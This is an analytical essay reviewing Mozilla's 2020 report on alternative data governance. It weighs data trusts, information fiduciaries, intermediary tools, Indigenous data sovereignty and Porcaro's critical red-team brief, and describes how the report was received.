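UK Biobank, which Hardinges mentions, would have been a better example. Since 2006 it has looked after genetic data and samples from about half a million people. It is a charitable company rather than a trust, but its directors have the duties of charity trustees, and stewarding the data is its main purpose.

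### Whether people can rely on a trustee

Porcaro's objections in the Mozilla brief are more interesting because he is not hostile to data trusts. Hardinges lists Porcaro's work among the inspirations for the ODI's definition, and quotes his idea that companies could put user data in an irrevocable trust run by a third party such as a nonprofit.

Abuse by a trusted party is hard to detect, especially on a platform where most activity is out of sight. Suppose a trustee gives a drug company access to patients' records on poor terms. The trustee may have been negligent, or may have made a bad decision that the law allows. Even if the patients found out, they might struggle to show which it was, because it is uncertain how fiduciary duties apply to data.

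Porcaro also argues that trust does not scale. People in a small community may know their trustee, or know someone who does, but copying the legal documents does not recreate that relationship in a national trust.

Delacroix and Lawrence partly answer the problem of scale by proposing many trusts with different aims, some publicly and some privately funded, rather than a single giant one. Competition would give trustees a reason to behave well, since people could switch trusts. But a small trust has less bargaining power, and switching protects only people who know that something is wrong.

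The Data Trusts Initiative, which promotes data trusts, responded to concerns about abuse by arguing that the duty of undivided loyalty is itself a safeguard (DTI, 2021). It presents trusts as an addition to regulation, so trustees would not be people's only protection. The argument has some merit, because a trustee who betrays the beneficiaries has broken a legal duty, while a platform that does the same thing may only have followed the terms its users accepted. But someone still has to discover the breach, and the regulator may not be much help. *Terms of Care* cites research in South Africa, where data protection authorities lack resources and communities often rely on customary processes instead. The researchers worried that data trusts could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

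### Fiduciary duties for technology companies

Van Geuns and Brandusescu use "data fiduciary" both for a company with a legal duty to the people whose data it collects and for a tool that stands between people and such companies.

The legal idea of "information fiduciaries" comes mainly from Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, who developed it partly with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. Balkin argues that the law should treat digital companies as fiduciaries because people depend on them and are vulnerable to them, much as patients are with doctors. The report mentions only a duty of care, but Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, of which loyalty is the most demanding. These duties would also "run with the data", so anyone who received data from the company would have to accept them too.

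Zittrain's *How to Exercise the Power You Didn’t Ask For* (2018) claims that the proposal has bipartisan appeal in Congress as a way to protect consumers without "heavy-handed government intervention". In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along these lines.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that the idea could work for companies like Facebook. Their own summary of the paper makes several objections:

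- Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Advertisers are the company's only paying customers, so it has little economic reason to put users first.
- A doctor has to know a patient's symptoms to treat them. Facebook does not have to follow people around the web in order to run a social network, and collects the data because that is the price it has chosen to charge.
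- Clients normally understand the basic terms of a fiduciary relationship. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits.

Khan and Pozen's larger worry was that a fiduciary law would make legislators complacent about Facebook's business model and market dominance, which they thought caused much of the harm.

Balkin replied that the model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, supports this with the example of financial services, where courts and policymakers have found no such conflict between duties. Balkin's argument seems stronger on this point. Managers who obey a costly pollution law do not breach their duties to shareholders, and the same would presumably be true of a law requiring loyalty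 to users.

The objection about business models is harder to answer. Balkin says that fiduciary duties would transform them, but according to Khan and Pozen he had explicitly ruled out dismantling behavioural advertising, which targets people using data about what they do. Both positions can be right only if a loyal company may still do a good deal of targeting. Users would mainly want to know how much targeting is allowed, which the word "loyalty" leaves unclear.

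Khan and Pozen disagree less with Balkin about monopoly. He accepts that the fiduciary model cannot replace antitrust law, but warns that antitrust alone might make some threats to privacy worse. He would also require companies to work with competitors' applications and let regulators inspect their algorithms, in return for keeping some of their legal immunity for what users post. These proposals go well beyond a duty of care, but Khan and Pozen's worry that Congress might pass only the fiduciary part still applies.

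Legal scholars have since tried to adapt the idea. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) accepts that people's relationships with Facebook, Google and TikTok are quite different from those with their doctors, and proposes a duty designed for privacy law. *Corporate Law’s Duty of Data Loyalty* argues that directors' duties under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already extend to personal data because businesses now depend on it. But directors owe those duties to the company and its shareholders, so users would benefit only when mistreating them also put the business at risk.

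### Tools that stand between people and companies

The tools that van Geuns and Brandusescu put under the same heading can work without a new law, but most do not come with a duty of loyalty either. As they stood in 2020, the examples were:

- **Solid:** a project by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to let people keep their data in storage they control and decide which applications can use it.
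- **digi.me:** an app in which people upload and store their data and choose who to share it with.
- **Jumbo Privacy:** a phone app that blocks trackers, helps people change their Facebook settings, tells Google and Amazon to delete voice recordings, and moves old tweets into offline storage.
- **Account aggregators:** Indian companies with a licence from the central bank, which help people gather their financial records from different places and pass them securely to a lender or bank.

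Solid and digi.me give people control over their data but leave them to make all the decisions, which is close to the burden that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted trustees to take over. Control over a copy of the data is also less useful if the company keeps its own copy, and people who need a service may have little choice about sharing their data.

Jumbo does more of the work itself, but it is a business with investors. By June 2020 it had raised $8 million from investors including venture capital firms and vice-presidents at Microsoft and Google. That August it had 5,000 paying customers, who chose their own price, so it had raised about $1,600 for each of them. The app may have served its customers well, but its investors would eventually want a return, and van Geuns and Brandusescu do not identify any legal duty that would have made Jumbo put its customers first.

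Account aggregators are closer to fiduciaries, because a regulator can presumably withdraw the licence of one that misbehaves. They have a clear practical benefit for many borrowers, whose alternative was emailing screenshots of their records. Van Geuns and Brandusescu also report a hope that the system would widen access to finance for "1 billion unbanked people in India". That number is hard to believe, since most Indian adults already had a bank account by 2020.

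Porcaro tells a story, inspired by research on a payment platform in Rajasthan, in which a government builds a tool for managing personal data that requires a mobile phone. People who cannot read well or do not have a phone have to ask a relative, a neighbour or a stranger to use it for them, and some of these helpers cheat them. The victims have trouble finding out or complaining because information about the system also comes by phone.

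### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is a claim about who has authority over a people's data, and it does not require any particular kind of organisation. An Indigenous people could exercise that authority through its own government, a licence, a cooperative or a trust. For example, Hardinges mentions a suggestion that data trusts could promote Māori data sovereignty.

Indigenous data sovereignty gives authority over data to the community, whereas most privacy law centres on the individual. If a ceremonial song belongs to the whole community, for example, one member's consent is not enough for a researcher to record it. Communities want the power to close some data about themselves to others, but they also want access to that data, because governments and other institutions have often withheld information from Indigenous Peoples.

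In Canada, the First Nations Information Governance Centre applies four principles known as OCAP:

- **Ownership:** a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
- **Control:** it decides how others carry out research on it and how they collect, use and share the data.
- **Access:** it can get data about itself, wherever that data is.
- **Possession:** it physically holds the data, which makes the other principles easier to enforce.

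The CARE principles, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, respond to a well-known standard for open data called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A government could publish a perfectly FAIR map of a people's sacred sites without ever asking them. The alliance argues that mainstream thinking about open data ignores history and differences in power, and CARE adds four safeguards:

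- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous Peoples should benefit from the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should have the power to govern it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous Peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

FAIR is mostly about whether people and machines can find and use a dataset, while CARE is about who decides how it is used and who benefits. A dataset can meet both standards, but where they conflict, CARE gives a community grounds to keep data closed.

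Traditional Knowledge Labels apply some of this to material already in circulation. Local Contexts, a group that helps Indigenous Peoples manage their cultural heritage and intellectual property, provides the labels as a set of black and white symbols. A community can use them to show, for instance, that a recording is sacred or meant only for a certain season. The US Library of Congress uses the labels on digitised recordings of Native Americans, in a joint project on preservation and access.

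The labels look rather like Creative Commons licences, but they are meant to educate people about a community's wishes. They depend on goodwill, because they don't stop anyone from copying a file. They probably work best with an institution like the Library of Congress, which controls how the public sees the recordings, and worst once a recording has spread online.

A more recent case is the Tucson Indian Center in Arizona, which has served the city's Native community since 1963 with health care, job training and emergency housing. Baysa, Lopez and Fred write in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms*, a sponsored article from November 2026, that for years nearly all the data the center collected "was designed to answer someone else's questions". This was true of its intake forms, satisfaction surveys and reporting measures. The center is now trying to change how it governs data, using a model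 based on Indigenous values.

Here the main problem was that outsiders' needs had shaped what the community's own organisation asked people. Possession was less of a problem because the organisation had collected the data all along. The center is also a service organisation in a city rather than a tribal government, so it may be less clear who has the authority to decide for the community.

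## Whether the models could shift power, and how the report was received

### The report's conclusions

Van Geuns and Brandusescu do not rank the seven models by how much power they would shift. They point out that the models often have entirely different objectives and that a project can mix them. They see "genuine potential" for data stewardship to open paths away from the approach of the big technology companies, but for all but a handful of the models, they found relatively few examples that could scale.

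The wording of "Shifting Power Through Data Governance" suggests more confidence in some models than in others. It says that cooperatives "can shift power to data subjects" and that a commons can address imbalances by widening access. It is more careful about trusts, which could help "aspirationally", and about fiduciaries, which could rebalance the relationship "theoretically". The difference seems to reflect how many working examples each model had more than how much power it might shift.

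"Shifting Power Through Data Governance" asks whether the initiatives in farming, health and transport credibly challenge the entire surveillance economy, in which companies profit from watching what people do, and answers "No". It leaves open whether alternative data governance is the answer, but concludes that shifting power through data governance "deserves a try" because data collection is growing faster than the systems of accountability that could protect people.

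The case that "Shifting Power Through Data Governance" makes for its models is hard to disagree with, partly because the report does not say what success would look like. Its answers to common questions set a low standard, suggesting that one way for people to gain more control is to have the technical means to give or revoke access to their data. By that standard, an app could shift power even if the companies it blocks carried on exactly as before.

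### What the landscape scan found

Baack, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *Alternative Data Governance Approaches*, describe six weeks of work on the companion scan in May and June 2020:

1. The team listed examples it already knew and ran some quick searches.
2. It sent out a public survey in seven languages, mainly through Twitter, and got 70 responses.
3. Seven regional researchers searched in local languages and spoke to activists, entrepreneurs and officials. Two covered Sub-Saharan Africa, two Latin America, and one each Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa.
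4. The team went through existing databases, including GovLab's list of data collaboratives.

An initiative qualified if it met at least one of Mozilla's three criteria for alternative data governance. The team left out official open data portals.

Of the 110 initiatives in the resulting database, about 84% were established projects rather than pilots, and a quarter were in health. Among those whose legal status the team could identify, 55% were non-profits, 20% were for-profit, 17% were connected to governments and 7% were cooperatives. The database therefore had about eight cooperatives at most, although they are the model that most clearly gives members a vote.

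The team found ample activity only in Western Europe and North America. The database contained no initiatives in Africa or Southeast Asia that claimed to give people more control over data, and only a few in Latin America. Some of this gap may come from the method, because Baack and colleagues built their concepts from North American and European discussions, and terms like "data trust" were hard to translate. They accept that a different framing might have turned up more initiatives.

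Such a framing might include the Kenya Tea Development Agency, an organisation owned by tea farmers that dates from the 1960s and began tracking production with a smart card in 2019. It used the data only for management and efficiency, but already had the ownership structure that a new data cooperative would have to build.

People also understood the question differently. Mozilla's survey, *What data governance projects/products inspire you?*, gave cooperatives, commons and trusts as examples, but many respondents suggested projects that publish data to influence governments, such as maps that challenge official figures. In the Middle East and North Africa, digital rights groups had more urgent problems, including government hacking and threats to free expression.

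Baack and colleagues sorted the initiatives into five types, according to what they offered and to whom:

- **Data donation:** people give their data to others, usually medical researchers, without expecting payment. Salus.coop, a Spanish health data cooperative, is the example.
- **Individual control:** people get tools to protect their data or decide who uses it, as with digi.me. This type includes services that help people sell their data.
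- **Group protection and empowerment:** a project uses data to defend the interests of a group, such as workers or an Indigenous people.
- **Public-facing data collection:** a project gathers data and publishes it. SaveEcoBot in Ukraine combines official air quality readings with those from residents' own sensors.
- **Data exchange networks:** organisations pool their data, as water professionals do in the California Data Collaborative.

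The team could not easily sort the initiatives by the seven models, because the models overlap and lack firm boundaries, and very few initiatives published anything about how they made decisions or who held them to account. Even those that did might mention only an elected board and an annual review. In Southeast Asia, only one project clearly stated on its website that it had a governing board.

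Driver's Seat is one of the easier cases to classify. Of the seven models, it fits the cooperative, and it falls under group protection and empowerment in the list of five types.

MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative, is harder to classify. Its members can store health, fitness, shopping, location and financial data, and let researchers or drug companies use it. According to *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms*, only members have the keys to their own encrypted data, so even MIDATA's managers cannot read it without permission. Van Geuns and Brandusescu do not discuss MIDATA, but it fits their definition of a cooperative. It also resembles a trust, because Baack and colleagues say it acts as a trustee, and a fiduciary, because it stores data much as digi.me does.

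Baack and colleagues do not assign MIDATA to a type. Data donation is probably closest, since Salus.coop does similar work, but individual control fits nearly as well. Because the types are based on purpose, two cooperatives with similar voting rules can belong to different types. MIDATA's members also decide individually who may use their data, which presumably makes it hard for the cooperative to bargain by withholding everyone's data.

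The scan cannot show whether the initiatives shifted power, because Baack and colleagues recorded what the initiatives claimed to do and did not check who used them or with what effect. They call their study "deliberately 'naive'" for this reason. Its 110 entries are evidence that many organisations promised something different from Facebook.

### Other ways to sort the models

In *Emerging models of data governance in the age of datafication* (2020), Micheli, Ponti and colleagues put power at the centre of their classification, defining data governance as the power relations between everyone who affects, or is affected by, the way data is used. They identified four models from more than 170 sources, most with a European focus. For each model, they examined who takes part, what participants want, who gets the value, what mechanisms they use and how mutual the relationship is.

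Their models match Mozilla's only roughly:

| Model in Micheli and colleagues | Nearest of Mozilla's seven | Who has a say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing pool | Collaborative, or a marketplace between organisations | The organisations that hold the data | One partner often dominates |
| Data cooperative | Cooperative, some commons and some trusts | The members | Few and small, and struggling to compete with big platforms |
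| Public data trust | Trust or collaborative | Public bodies, with citizens mostly consulted | Small pilots that companies join voluntarily |
| Personal data sovereignty | Fiduciary tools and some consumer marketplaces | Individuals, through companies' tools | Few users, and most people lack the time or skill |

Micheli and colleagues describe no counterpart to Indigenous data sovereignty. They also leave out a legal duty of loyalty for technology companies, because they deliberately set legislation aside. They classify MIDATA as a cooperative.

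The four models are more useful than the seven for judging whether data governance can shift power, because they make it easier to see who is left out. In one data sharing pool, the traffic app Waze gives cities live traffic data and gets information about roadworks and closures in return. Both sides gain, but the drivers whose reports make the data valuable have no part in the agreement. Barcelona has tried using clauses in its procurement contracts to require suppliers to give the city any data of public value, so it does not have to rely on their goodwill.

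A more recent scheme, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the list of models with a grid of five resources used in AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and eight functions taken from Ostrom's principles. An organisation can occupy several of the 40 cells, so overlap is no longer a problem. But filling in the grid requires knowing how an organisation actually makes and enforces its rules, and Baack and colleagues mostly could not find that information.

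The grid also shows a weakness in any plan based on data alone. A data cooperative may lack the computing power to do much with its data. The paper argues that shared control over a single resource is fragile, and that a data cooperative becomes durable only when paired with an arrangement for computing. Van Geuns and Brandusescu touch on this only when they mention cooperatives that offer alternatives to corporate cloud services.

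### The case against stewardship

Mozilla introduced its red-team brief with the words "We are optimistic". Porcaro (2020), in *What Could Go Wrong?*, was much less so. His general argument, which opens the last of the chapters on Mozilla's site and runs through it, goes roughly like this:

1. Mozilla wants to shift economic and social power, but many of the initiatives in the scan have more modest aims, such as making data available or improving privacy.
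2. One person's use of data does not stop anyone else from using it, and companies can infer what they are not told. A steward can therefore rarely control the supply.
3. If people treat stewardship as the cure for the surveillance economy, it may make exploiting people's lives for profit seem acceptable, as long as someone does it "responsibly".
4. Shifting power would at a minimum mean uprooting the targeted advertising on which much of big tech relies.
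5. Data stewardship is therefore too narrow. Real change needs new policy and a popular movement.

The scan supports the first premise fairly well. Most initiatives for individuals offered more control or some reward for sharing, but most for groups or the general public made data available or easier to use. Publishing data does not force anyone to act on it. In one of Porcaro's stories, neighbourhoods adopt an app for reporting potholes and broken streetlights, and the city ignores it. After a failed lawsuit, more than 90% of the problems remain unfixed.

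The second premise is strongest for consumer data. Porcaro imagines a data cooperative that finds few buyers because brokers can already learn enough from people's apps, browsing and payments. In this scenario, only members who sell very sensitive information about their health or emotions earn anything, and buyers aim their offers for it at people with low incomes and poor credit.

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes how US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data and used it to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Data about some people can expose a much larger group, so keeping your own data in a careful cooperative is only a partial defence. This argument is weaker where nobody else has the information.

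The worry about legitimising exploitation resembles Khan and Pozen's objection to information fiduciaries, and Porcaro credits them among his sources. The worry applies best to marketplaces, which put a price on privacy. A public map of deforestation, or a First Nation's control of its own records, seems less likely to make targeted advertising more respectable. Porcaro gives no case in which stewardship led lawmakers to drop a stricter rule.

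His fourth premise is plausible for Google and Facebook, but less plausible when applied to every company with power over data. Uber's power over drivers comes largely from its control of their work, so a ban on targeted advertising would not remove it. Colorado's pay transparency law gave those drivers information without regulating advertising.

Porcaro adds that ending targeted advertising would indirectly threaten Mozilla, which relies heavily on commercial search engines for funding. Mozilla deserves credit for publishing this point. Its reliance on search engines gave it a financial reason to prefer experiments with stewardship to an attack on advertising, though there is no evidence that this influenced the research.

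### Who could be left out or harmed

A stewardship project can also shift power towards the wrong people. In Mozilla's *Part II*, Porcaro imagines parents of children with chronic conditions forming a data cooperative. Every parent can in principle join and vote, but the cooperative recruits by word of mouth and meets during the working day, when many parents can't attend. Its families are therefore richer and whiter than the patient population as a whole. A company uses their data to build a tool that predicts severe illness, and the tool produces worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic patients.

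*Terms of Care* cites some researchers who want communities to be able to name representatives, in keeping with their existing structures of power and responsibility. This would help parents who work during the day, though it would help them less if those structures were what excluded them.

An agreement that helps one group may do nothing for others. In another story, British drivers use their legal right to request data and win a fairer pay system, but sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies keep their discriminatory system in the United States, where drivers lack that right, and in Thailand, where drivers have less economic leverage.

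Sometimes data is dangerous simply because it exists. Porcaro describes an activist group that collects immigrants' stories and places them with a trustee, promising to release each one only after the storyteller has died. Five years later a harsher government obtains a warrant, identifies the storytellers and arrests several of them, though neither the group nor the trustee has been disloyal. Porcaro based the scenario on a real oral history archive, Boston College's tapes about the IRA, and concludes that the safest option is often not to collect the data.

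### Whether the attempt was still worth making

Mozilla's case for experimenting withstands much of this criticism, because van Geuns and Brandusescu had already conceded that the initiatives did not threaten the surveillance economy. Porcaro thinks that probably none of the initiatives will scale, but says this would not make the models defective. A cooperative that helps a few thousand drivers may be worth having even if it has no effect on Google.

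Deciding which experiments to run is harder. Saying that an experiment "deserves a try" does not distinguish between a forest map, which would lose its funders some money if it failed, and an archive of immigrants' stories, where failure may get people deported and no lesson for the next project would make up for that.

Experiments are also of little use as evidence unless someone measures the results. Baack and colleagues hoped that later studies would compare the initiatives' claims with their actual impact. However, the March 2021 update described in Mozilla's *Database of Initiatives* (2021) added organisations that support the field but no findings about whether the original 110 initiatives had worked. The Lab's later grants mostly paid for prototypes, and that is an early stage to look for a shift in power.

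### Reception

The report seems to have attracted little attention, most of it uncritical. DataEthics.eu's *A Huge Bunch of People Work on Alternative Data Governance Models* summarises the seven models, largely in Mozilla's own words, and raises no objections. The closest it comes to one is a remark that its author calls data fiduciaries "personal data stores". DataEthics.eu was not a neutral reviewer, because Mozilla's database lists it as a supporting organisation, which the article discloses. A post on the Humane Tech Community forum, *Mozilla Data Futures Lab*, called the research "very interesting" and copied out the key takeaways.

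Companies could use Mozilla's attention as publicity. CitizenMe, which offers people control over their personal data, announced that it had been "cited as a leader in the data space". CitizenMe's founder, Deakins, made the announcement in *Mozilla spotlights CitizenMe as leading the way in building 'empowered data'*, which refers to the follow-up study "What Helps?" rather than the 2020 report. The passages it quotes describe what such companies do, but do not call CitizenMe a leader. Porcaro had warned that initiatives might use the language of stewardship for branding.

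Only one scholarly citation of the report has turned up, though there may well be others. It comes from Andrus and Villeneuve, who cite the report only for the point that people have proposed a range of alternative models. They take their definition of data governance from Micheli and colleagues, and their accounts of cooperatives and trusts from other sources. They find both models promising for managing sensitive data about race, gender and sexuality, but doubt that cooperatives or trusts will form unless outside pressure makes companies handle that data responsibly.

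No law or government policy paper has been found that draws on the report. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls the four models of Micheli and colleagues the closest earlier classification of data governance and omits Mozilla's seven from its survey of the literature. It does include Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, which it describes as one of the cleanest examples of volunteers producing AI training data as a commons.
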